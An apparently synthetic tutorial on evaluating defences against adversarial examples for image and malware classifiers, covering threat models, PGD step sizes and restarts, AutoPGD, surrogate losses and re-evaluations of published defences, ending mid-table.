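# Evaluating adversarial defences against adaptive white-box attackers, including defences with non-differentiable components

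## What a white-box evaluation measures

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning system gives a wrong output. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change is too small to see, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported such images for deep neural networks and found that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers have since proposed many defences, which alter how a network learns, clean its inputs or try to detect suspicious ones. They usually test a defence by attacking it and counting the failures. In a white-box evaluation, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and how the defence works. The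 result still depends on the strength of the attack, because a weak attack can fail even against a weak defence.

The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, roughly the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The network's answer changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store so small a change. The attack therefore worked on the numbers entering the network, and rounding might have erased the change if the attacker could only submit image files. An evaluator has to specify where the attacker's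 control begins, then test everything from that point to the final decision (the pipeline).

Goodfellow and his co-authors found the change with a gradient. A loss function L(θ, x, y) gives a high number when a network with parameters θ does badly on an input x whose true label is y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss. The attacker holds θ fixed and differentiates with respect to x instead. The resulting gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. Their fast gradient sign method moves every value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises it:

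x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

A linear model shows why such small shifts matter. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight changes the output by εmn. This total grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random noise has no comparable effect because its contributions to the output cancel on average. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of gradient-sign examples, and two networks trained on randomly perturbed images misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Later attacks, notably projected gradient descent (PGD), take many small gradient-sign steps and return to the permitted region after each one.

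### The worst case and its estimate

The permitted region is defined by a perturbation budget ε, which sets its size, and a norm, which measures distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker can change every value by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values by a large amount if the rest stay the same. For example, CIFAR-10 is a common test set of 32-by-32 colour images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. An ℓ2 budget of that size would also allow the attacker to change one value from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A robustness figure for one norm therefore can't be used as a figure for the other.

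With the region fixed, the quantity of interest has an exact definition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write S for the set of allowed perturbations and define the risk of a model as

ρ(θ) = E₍x,y₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each labelled input, the attacker picks the perturbation δ that maximises the loss, and the expectation averages these maximum losses over the data. The attack solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and robust training chooses θ to make the whole expression small. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ρ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under attack, including those it gets wrong without one. Robust accuracy is one minus that share. Some evaluators instead report the average or median distance to the nearest adversarial example, which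 suits attacks that search for the smallest change.

Evaluators usually cannot compute the maximum exactly, because the loss of a neural network is a complicated function of thousands of variables. Random sampling is no substitute, because it can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. An evaluator therefore runs an attack, which returns one candidate perturbation per input, and reports how many inputs the classifier still gets right.

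The accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because every input the attack breaks is vulnerable, but the attack may fail on other vulnerable inputs. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes the same point in terms of risk, which any particular attack underestimates, and calls the gap the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A high score alone does not show whether a model has few adversarial examples or high obscurity.

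Evaluators should therefore also pool their attacks input by input. Suppose a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right before any attack. One attack then breaks 4,000 of them and another breaks 3,500, with 2,000 images in common. The attacks give robust accuracies of 55% and 60% separately, but together they break 5,500 images, which lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy to 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-example count over a comparison of averages. The pooled figure is still an upper bound, and a further attack may lower it.

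A defender who claims robustness has to show that no attack can succeed, and one working attack refutes the claim, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. An attack may fail because the model is robust, or because the attacker stopped too early, maximised the wrong quantity or followed a gradient that carried no information. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because they were applied incorrectly, and that these errors are correctable but hard to catch. They ask defenders to try as hard as they can, once the defence is finished, to show that it does not work. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robustness, but current methods mostly suit networks designed with the proof in mind.

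### The threat model

A claim of robustness is meaningful only relative to a particular attacker. The threat model describes what that attacker wants, what changes they may make, and what they know. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because a defence without one is either impossible or trivial to refute.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the system must give one particular wrong answer. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for the reverse error. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so an attacker shows more by succeeding at one, and a defender shows more by resisting untargeted attacks. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, partly because an untargeted attack could succeed there by making the system mistake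 a German shepherd for a Doberman, which hardly counts as a failure.

An evaluation must restrict the attacker's capabilities, because an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon, or edit the network's weights. Most image research restricts the attacker to a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, on the assumption that a small change does not alter the image's true class. Real attackers don't have to stay within such a budget, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-based threat model is "highly limited". They defend robustness to tiny perturbations as a necessary condition, since a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. Withstanding tiny perturbations does not show that a system can withstand other attacks. In malware detection, a norm makes little sense, and the natural constraint is that the altered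 program must remain malicious.

The field takes its assumption about what an attacker knows from cryptography. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, the designer of a secure system assumes that the adversary knows how it works. This assumption is useful even for a company that never publishes its weights, because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands a black-box attacker, who sees only outputs or works from examples made on another model. A defence tested only against black-box attackers may still fail against one with full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose users cannot reach the underlying model may warrant a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system, but they say that even then it is unreasonable to assume that the defence algorithm stays secret.

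Kerckhoffs' principle still allows a defence to keep some secrets, just as a public cipher can have a secret key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace such a secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both requirements, because the attacker knows their distribution and can plan for it but cannot know the next draw. A single random vector that the defender keeps hidden and adds to the network's output every time fails the second requirement. The attacker has the weights, so they can compute the original output and subtract it from what the system returns, which reveals the vector after one query. Athalye and colleagues make the same distinction in their definition of the white-box setting, which gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the defence, and access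 to the distribution of any test-time randomness but not to its values.

The stated threat model limits both what the defence claims and which attacks can refute it. If a paper claims that its defence withstands ℓ2 perturbations of norm up to 1.5, an attack must stay within that bound to refute the claim. Finding adversarial examples that exceed the bound but are tiny in the ℓ∞ norm would be useful research, and might show that the defence has little practical value. In Carlini and colleagues' terms, however, it would not be a break, because the paper never claimed robustness to those perturbations.

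Defenders should not artificially limit the attacker's computation. Athalye and colleagues reject limits such as "fewer than several thousand attack iterations" and add that a model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find than if it takes one. Some computational limit may be reasonable. Mądry and colleagues compare their own restriction, to attackers who use only gradients, with the cryptographer's restriction to adversaries who compute in polynomial time. But this comparison does not justify a cap on steps, because cryptographers exclude computations that no adversary could carry out, while an attacker who can run 100 steps of gradient descent can nearly always run 1,000.

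Athalye and colleagues give a short example of a claim that meets these requirements: the defended classifier keeps 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ distortion of at most 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Anyone with the test set, the code and the weights can try to refute it by finding perturbations within 0.031 that reduce accuracy below 90%. A paper that says only that its method "improves robustness" gives critics no specific claim to refute.

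### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

Giving the attacker full knowledge of a defence is useful only if the evaluator uses that knowledge in the attack. An oblivious attack ignores the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a study of defences that add a detector to a classifier, describes three adversaries. The "zero-knowledge" adversary makes adversarial examples for the classifier alone, unaware of the detector. A second adversary knows the detection scheme and how the detector was trained, but does not have the trained detector. The "perfect-knowledge" adversary also has the detector's parameters and searches for inputs that fool the classifier and the detector at once.

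An oblivious attack can show only that a defence is useless, by defeating it. According to Carlini and colleagues, the 2017 study included the zero-knowledge adversary only to show that some detectors failed even against it. Its authors came to regret not saying so explicitly, because later papers cited the study to justify testing against that adversary alone.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the designers change the defence in response to an attack, that attack is no longer adaptive, and they need a new one aimed at the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare this new attack to the final run on held-out test data in ordinary machine learning. Running a well-known attack with its default settings does not count as adaptive, however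 strong the attack has been elsewhere, because its inventors tuned it against other systems.

### The record in 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), covering the papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attack although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, each within the original paper's threat model. The other two defences trained their networks on adversarial examples, and the new attacks could not push their accuracy below what the papers had claimed.

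In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences. The designers had already tested almost all of these against adaptive attacks, but the re-examination reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below the claimed figure, though not necessarily to zero. Most of the thirteen added no robustness over a baseline model.

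Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the failure of all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole literature. They did fix the selection before they knew the results. They criticise how the defences were tested and do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how it should change for their own. The stronger attacks used existing technical tools, adapted to each defence.

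## Choosing the number of steps and the step size in projected gradient descent

Tramèr and colleagues kept their thirteen attacks as close as they could to plain gradient descent, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). An evaluator running PGD has to choose the number of steps, the step size, the starting point and how many times to repeat the attack. For one of the thirteen defences, better choices reduced accuracy from the 48% its designers had reported to 7%.

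### One iteration of the attack

PGD searches for a high value of the loss within the permitted region around an original image x. (The word "descent" refers to the equivalent task of lowering the negative of the loss.) It starts at some point x₀ in that region. At step t, the attacker computes the gradient gₜ = ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y), which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the next image is

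xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) )

and under an ℓ2 budget it is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₂ )

Here α is the step size, ‖gₜ‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of the gradient, and Π is the projection back into the permitted region.

Mądry and colleagues draw the starting point x₀ uniformly at random from the permitted region. The basic iterative method works in the same way as ℓ∞ PGD, except that it starts at the original image.

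Taking the sign of the gradient g, or dividing g by its length, discards its size and keeps the information about which way to move. If the loss is roughly linear near xₜ, a small move v changes it by about the sum of vᵢgᵢ over all pixel values. When each entry of v can be at most α in size, this sum is largest if every vᵢ has size α and the same sign as gᵢ, which gives the ℓ∞ update. When the length of v can be at most α, the sum is largest if v points along the gradient, which gives the ℓ2 update. A pixel value with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as one with a large gradient under ℓ∞, but hardly moves under ℓ2.

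The projection is easy to compute for both norms. Under ℓ∞, the attacker moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to exactly ε away. Under ℓ2, if the perturbation is longer than ε, the attacker scales it down to length ε. The attacker then clips every value to the valid range, usually 0 to 1. Clipping cannot push the image out of the permitted region, because the original values lie in the valid range and so clipping never moves a value farther from its original.

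For a pixel value of 0.98 and ε = 0.03, the budget allows values from 0.95 to 1.01. If the random start puts the value at 0.995 and its gradient is positive, a step of α = 0.01 raises it to 1.005. The projection leaves this unchanged because it is within the budget, but clipping then lowers it to 1, the maximum valid pixel value. The attacker updates every value at once in each of the N iterations.

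### How far the steps can reach

Each ℓ∞ step moves a pixel value by at most α, so N steps move it by at most Nα. A value that starts at the original needs Nα to be at least ε to reach the edge of its range. A value that starts at one edge, as a random start allows, needs 2ε to reach the other. (A black or white pixel can move in only one direction, so its whole range is ε wide.)

Suppose that an evaluator uses a budget of ε = 0.01, a step size of α = 0.001 and N = 10 steps, so that Nα equals ε. If the attack starts from the original image, a pixel value reaches the edge of the allowed range only if all ten gradients have the same sign. If one gradient has the opposite sign, the value finishes only 0.008 from its original value. With a random start, half of the values begin more than ε from the edge towards which the gradient pushes them, so they cannot reach it even if the sign never changes.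 For example, a value that starts 0.01 below its original value and increases at every step only returns to the original. The evaluator would report a budget of 0.01, but the attack could not use all of it.

This also happens under ℓ2. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), which confines perturbations to subspaces of different sizes, found that some standard step sizes never brought the perturbation to length ε, so the effective budget was well below the stated one. The step size used in the study comes from treating the attack's path as a random walk. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, N steps of length α typically carry the attack only α√N from its start, so α has to be about ε/√N, or ε/10 for 100 steps.

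A widely used rule sets the step size α to 2.5ε/N, where N is the number of steps, so 100 steps gives α = ε/40. The 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues, the usual reference for PGD, gives specific settings rather than this formula. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, for a total step length of 1.3ε. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, they trained against 7 steps of size 2, a total of 1.75ε, and tested with 20 steps of the same size, a total of 5ε.

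Under this rule, the N steps of size α total 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the 2ε-wide region from edge to edge with a fifth of the steps left for moving along the boundary. But this holds only if the gradient keeps a nearly constant direction. If a share q of the steps goes the right way and the rest go the wrong way, the net movement is Nα(2q − 1), so a value that has to cross the full 2ε needs nine in ten steps to go the right way. That may be realistic on a smooth loss, but it is not on a jagged one, and defences often make the loss more jagged.

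A large fixed step size α limits how precisely the attack can maximise the loss. If the loss is highest when a pixel value is 0.004 above the original, steps of 0.003 take the value to 0.003 above, then 0.006, then back to 0.003, so it never gets closer than 0.001. These errors add up over the thousands of values in an image. Values for which the loss is highest at the edge of their allowed range do not have this problem, because the projection stops them exactly there.

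*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that, under conditions that include a small perturbation budget and a small step size α, PGD with high probability comes within order √α of a local optimum in order 1/α² steps. Halving the step size therefore divides the distance bound by about 1.4 and multiplies the bound on the number of steps by four. The paper also proves that once PGD is near the optimum, it can keep getting closer if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

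In tests, PGD has worked better with longer steps than the 2.5ε/N rule gives. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) ran PGD for 150 iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models with step sizes from ε down to ε/75, and kept the best of ten runs for each. A step of ε/10 did best on average under ℓ∞, and ε/4 was best or close to best under ℓ2. The rule would have given ε/60, near the smallest step tested. These experiments concentrated on large budgets and a few models, so they do not establish ε/10 as a universal setting.

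### The Ensemble Diversity re-evaluation

The settings worked through above, 10 steps of 0.001 with a budget of 0.01, come from the published evaluation of Ensemble Diversity, a 2019 defence that combines the predictions of several networks. Its training objective rewards each network for accuracy and the group for disagreeing about the less likely classes. The designers hoped that an image that fools one network would be less likely to fool the others. They tested the ensemble against many attacks and reported 48.4% accuracy for their strongest version on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01.

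Tramèr and colleagues expected a standard attack to work because nothing in the training objective seemed likely to spoil the gradients. They also noticed two odd results. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, above the 27.8% of a leading model trained on adversarial examples, a result not discussed in the paper's main text. The basic iterative method also tended to beat PGD, although the two attacks differ only in where they start. This is probably because the N steps of size α added up to exactly ε, so an attack that started at the original image could just reach the edge of the region, while one that started at a random point often could not.

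The length of the list of attacks gave little reassurance. Three of them (PGD, the basic iterative method and a version with momentum) are so alike that when one fails the others probably will too, and all three used 10 steps of ε/10. Tramèr and colleagues took the designers' own code and trained networks and changed the attack in stages:

| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps of 0.001 | 48% |
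| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack added (Brendel and Bethge) | 5% |
| The different attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Tripling the step size lowered robust accuracy by 22 points, more than any other change, without adding computation. It increased the total distance the attack could move from ε to 3ε, enough to cross the allowed region. Adding steps lowered accuracy by another 16 points, but using more than 250 had no further effect.

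PGD had now stopped improving with 7% of the images still correctly classified, a figure that could have been mistaken for the true robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack by Brendel and Bethge, which starts from a misclassified image well outside the budget and follows the decision boundary back towards the original image, whereas PGD starts near the original and moves outwards. Tramèr and colleagues made the starting images with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.15, fifteen times the real one. Twenty steps of the new attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repetitions reduced it to zero.

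The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the changes, since 250 steps of the original size would also have crossed the region. But improving only PGD's settings reduced the defence's accuracy from 48% to 7%.

### Showing that the attack has converged

To catch this kind of failure, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of iterations on at least a few inputs. The curve should level off, and if it is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps. They also suggest plotting the loss for a single input. The loss should move in the attacker's favour at most steps, and if it jumps up and down instead, a smaller step size may help.

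The loss and accuracy curves can differ, so it is useful to have both. Accuracy changes only when the model starts to misclassify an image, so it can stay flat while the loss on correctly classified images is still rising and bringing them closer to misclassification. The loss can also keep rising on images the model already gets wrong, without raising the attack's success rate. An evaluator should therefore look at the loss on the images the model still classifies correctly.

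The attacker can also use any point of the run, not just the last. In their attack on another of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues counted an image as broken if any intermediate point fooled the model, even if the final point did not. This count cannot fall as the run continues, which makes the curve easier to read.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing whether the number of steps N is large enough by doubling it and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. The evaluator should keep the step size α fixed. Under the 2.5ε/N rule, doubling N halves α, so the longer run takes smaller steps but can't move any farther in total. If the attack was limited by how far it could move, the test would not reveal this.

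The number of steps needed depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues say that it generally grows with the perturbation budget and shrinks as the step size increases. For CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they expect white-box attacks with a step size of 1/255 to converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations. Even 100 such steps cover a total distance of 12.5 times the budget. Carlini and colleagues also cite a case that took a million iterations, so a step count that was enough for one defence is weak evidence that it will be enough for another.

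Tramèr and colleagues describe an attack that seemed to have converged. They first ran it for 100 steps against a defence built from adversarially trained detectors. Using 200 steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, which they took as one of several reasons to think that little further reduction was possible.

A flat curve shows only that this attack, with this step size and starting point, has stopped improving. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes from 2ε to ε/100. At every step size, the runs tended to level off at a lower loss than the best another method reached. Croce and Hein conclude that the number of iterations alone is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. An evaluator should repeat the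 convergence plot at several step sizes and from several starting points.

### Why restarts help

The loss has many local maxima within the permitted region, and the starting point determines which of them the attack reaches. Mądry and colleagues examined these maxima by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima lay about as far apart as pairs of random points in the region, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will find much better maxima than PGD does.

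One run can be too few despite the clustering, because small differences in loss matter for an image close to the decision boundary, where one maximum may be misclassified and another classified correctly. The same paper's results on MNIST show this effect. A network trained on adversarial examples kept 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps, 91.8% against one run of 100 steps, 90.4% against 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. Here the restarts reduced accuracy more than the additional steps did, though 20 runs of 40 steps also took eight times as much computation as one run of 100.

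An image counts as robust only if every run fails on it. If a single run succeeds on an image with probability 0.2, ten independent runs all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Restarts therefore help most on images that the attack breaks sometimes, and don't help when every starting point leads to the same failure, such as when the gradient is zero throughout the region. Carlini and colleagues report that earlier work found at least ten random starting points effective. According to Tramèr and colleagues, several random restarts per image can raise the success rate by 10% or more.

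The evaluator has to split a fixed amount of computation between longer runs and more restarts. If the steps are too few or too small to cross the allowed perturbation region, restarting mostly repeats the same failure, so it makes sense to settle the step size and the number of steps first. The evaluator should then report the step size, the number of steps, the number of restarts and how they were chosen, as Carlini and colleagues ask, because a figure labelled only "accuracy under PGD" could come from attacks with different settings.

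### AutoPGD

Croce and Hein designed a version of PGD, called Auto-PGD, that adjusts the step size during the run, so the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations. The attack begins with very large steps to explore the region and shortens them when progress slows.

Each iteration first takes an ordinary PGD step from xₜ to a provisional point zₜ₊₁. It then combines this step with the previous movement:

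xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (zₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

The last term is the momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous movement and steadies the path while the steps are long. The first step size is 2ε, which is enough to move any value across its whole range in one step.

The algorithm reviews the step size at checkpoints fixed in advance. For a run of 100 iterations, Croce and Hein's formula puts these at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals get shorter because the later part of the run is meant for fine adjustment. At each checkpoint, the algorithm halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

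- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches runs that circle among the same points, where many steps can raise the loss without exceeding the highest loss found so far. Whenever the algorithm halves the step size, it also returns to the highest-loss point and searches around it in smaller steps. A run that failed every check would be taking steps of ε/64 after iteration 93.

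Because AutoPGD's checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations, the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. The longer run explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first and ends higher. To apply the doubling test to AutoPGD, an evaluator therefore has to run the attack twice from the start, with different totals, rather than compare two points on one loss curve.

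Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six versions of PGD that used fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. They gave every attack the same number of iterations and tested 43 models designed for ℓ∞ robustness. Using the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers, AutoPGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The comparison is demanding because the best fixed version could differ from model to model. On most of the models where AutoPGD lost, the extreme step size of 2ε worked best, which Croce and Hein attribute to gradient masking.

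AutoPGD's average gain was small. It left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. With two other losses, the gains were 1.0 and 1.9 points, though the choice of loss made a larger difference (see the next section). AutoPGD is therefore only slightly stronger than well-tuned PGD, and it is mainly useful as protection against bad tuning. In the Ensemble Diversity evaluation, a poor step size alone left robust accuracy 22 points higher. Croce and Hein include two versions of AutoPGD in AutoAttack, their standard suite of attacks.

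### An ℓ∞ attack without the sign

Reasonable settings don't help if the code does something else. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, a 2019 defence, tries to detect adversarial examples with two tests. It adds random noise to an input and rejects the input if the predictions change too much. It also runs a gradient attack on the input and rejects it if the attack needs too many steps to change the prediction. An adversarial example might pass the noise test by lying deep inside the wrong class, but then the attack should need many steps to change its prediction, so it would fail the second test.

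Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious when they compared two of the designers' results. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time with a margin loss, which compares the score of the true class with the highest score of any other class. Success rates with these two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most. Tramèr and colleagues then read the code and found that the designers' own version of ℓ∞ PGD added α times the raw gradient instead of α times its sign. The designers later told them that they had left out the sign intentionally.

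If the update uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, the length of each step depends on the size of the gradient. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient's length is often 10⁻⁵ or less when the network is confident in its answer, and can be as large as 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. With a step size of α = 0.01, a gradient of length 10⁻⁵ changes each pixel value by at most 10⁻⁷. At that rate, changing a value by 0.1 would take a million steps, compared with ten steps using the sign.

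The attack therefore stalled on the images the network was most confident about, and the results counted these images as robust. An overconfident network would look more robust than a less confident one that makes the same decisions. The margin loss was less affected because its gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. Leaving out the division by ‖gₜ‖₂ in an ℓ2 attack would distort the result in the same way.

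The designers had also left the sign function out of the defence's step-counting test. The test used the number of steps to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, but with raw gradients, a confident input can need many steps even if the boundary is close. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the sign function.

Their own attack ran 100 steps of PGD, using the sign of the gradient, to make a high-confidence adversarial example. It then searched the straight line between that example and the original image for a blend that was stable under noise but close enough to the decision boundary to pass the step-counting test. Checking 1,000 evenly spaced blends sometimes missed the right one, which could lie less than a ten-thousandth of the way along the line, so they used a binary search. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1%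 on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples.

### Step counts in recent papers

Twenty steps is still a common choice. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths that PGD takes, uses 20 steps of ε/4 from a single random start and describes its step size as consistent with common evaluation protocols. Mądry and colleagues used the same number of steps and the same step size relative to ε for their hardest CIFAR-10 test in 2017. The steps can cover a total distance of 5ε, which is ample, and one start per image suits a study that follows individual paths. A defence evaluation with the same settings would miss the gains from restarts, and steps as large as ε/4 would limit how well the attack could converge.

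Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, propose a defence for a malware classifier that uses 2,381 numerical features of a program. When the classifier is uncertain, the defence rounds the features more coarsely and gives weight to a second classifier. They test it with 20 steps of PGD at a step size of ε/10, which can move a feature by at most 2ε in total. This is the full width of the allowed range, so a feature can cross it only if the gradient points the same way at every step. At ε = 0.1, they report that this attack succeeds 71.6% of the time without the defence and 35.2% with it.

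There is good reason to doubt that the attack had converged. Without the defence, its target was an ordinary network, and PGD usually defeats such networks almost completely. Mądry and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 networks kept at most 3.5% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD. The comparison is loose because malware features are not pixels, but the attack's 28% failure rate on an unprotected network still needs an explanation.

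In Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's evaluation, AutoPGD had a lower success rate than plain PGD, both without the defence (69.3%) and with it (31.2%). They do not state AutoPGD's budget, and a smaller budget than PGD's could account for the difference. If the budgets were equal, the result would suggest a fault in how they ran AutoPGD, which normally succeeds more often than plain PGD.

An attacker also has to approximate the gradient of the rounding, and attacks with approximate gradients generally need more steps. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi built an attack that allows for the rounding, but they capped it at 50 queries, and it succeeded only 31.5% of the time, less often than the plain 20-step attack. Their confidence intervals, from five random seeds, are narrow, but they only measure how much the result varies between runs of the same attack, and an attack that stops too early will do so with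 every seed. The 35.2% is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and probably a loose one. A longer run with more reach, tested first on the unprotected network until it succeeds almost every time, would give a much better estimate.

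## Choosing what the attack maximises

An attacker wants to change the system's decision, but the decision has no useful gradient. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest logit (the arg max). If the logits for cat, dog and frog are 2, 1 and 0, the answer is "cat". If a slight change to the image moves them to 1.9, 1.1 and 0, the answer is still "cat". The decision stays constant until another logit overtakes the highest one and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. The same is true of a detector that accepts or rejects an input by comparing a score with a threshold.

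The attack therefore follows the gradient of a surrogate loss, which depends on the scores behind the decision. A surrogate loss does not help with components earlier in the pipeline that also lack a usable gradient. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues count nine different losses in the attacks that broke the thirteen defences in the 2020 re-examination.

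Tramèr and colleagues want the surrogate loss to be consistent, meaning a higher value always brings the attack closer to success. An attack that maximises an inconsistent loss can reach the highest value in the permitted region without changing the decision. More steps and restarts cannot fix this, and a convergence plot may not reveal it, because the loss can level off as usual.

An attack can still succeed with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR, one of the thirteen defences, takes a majority vote among three networks that compute at different numerical precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and attacked the average. They knew this loss was inconsistent with the vote, which two networks can decide, whereas the average also depends on the third. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. Inconsistency matters when an attack fails, because the evaluator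 can't tell whether the defence or the loss was responsible.

### Cross-entropy and margin losses

Write z(i) for the logit of class i, y for the true class and r for the highest-scoring wrong class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, p(i) = exp z(i) / Σ exp z(j). Three losses are common in attacks on classifiers:

cross-entropy = −log p(y) = log( Σ exp z(j) ) − z(y)

margin = z(r) − z(y)

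difference of logits ratio (DLR) = ( z(r) − z(y) ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

In the last formula, z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. Croce and Hein introduced this loss.

The margin and the DLR loss are positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy does not quite meet the definition of consistency, because it can be higher when the classifier is right than when it is wrong. If the true class has probability 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the classifier is right and the loss is 0.92. If the true class has 0.45 and a single other class has 0.55, the classifier is wrong but the loss is 0.80. This rarely matters if the attack can raise the loss enough. With ten classes, a loss above 2.3 means the true class has probability below 0.1, so some other class must have a higher probability.

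Cross-entropy has a more serious numerical problem. Its gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The true class has weight p(y) − 1 and every other class i has weight p(i). When the network is almost certain of the true class, all of these weights are close to zero. The table multiplies the cat, dog and frog logits by 10 and by 200, with "cat" as the true class:

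| Logits | Cross-entropy: weight on true logit | Margin: weight on true logit | Value of DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | −0.33 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 20, 10, 0 | −0.000045 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 400, 200, 0 | about −10⁻⁸⁷ | −1 | −0.5 |

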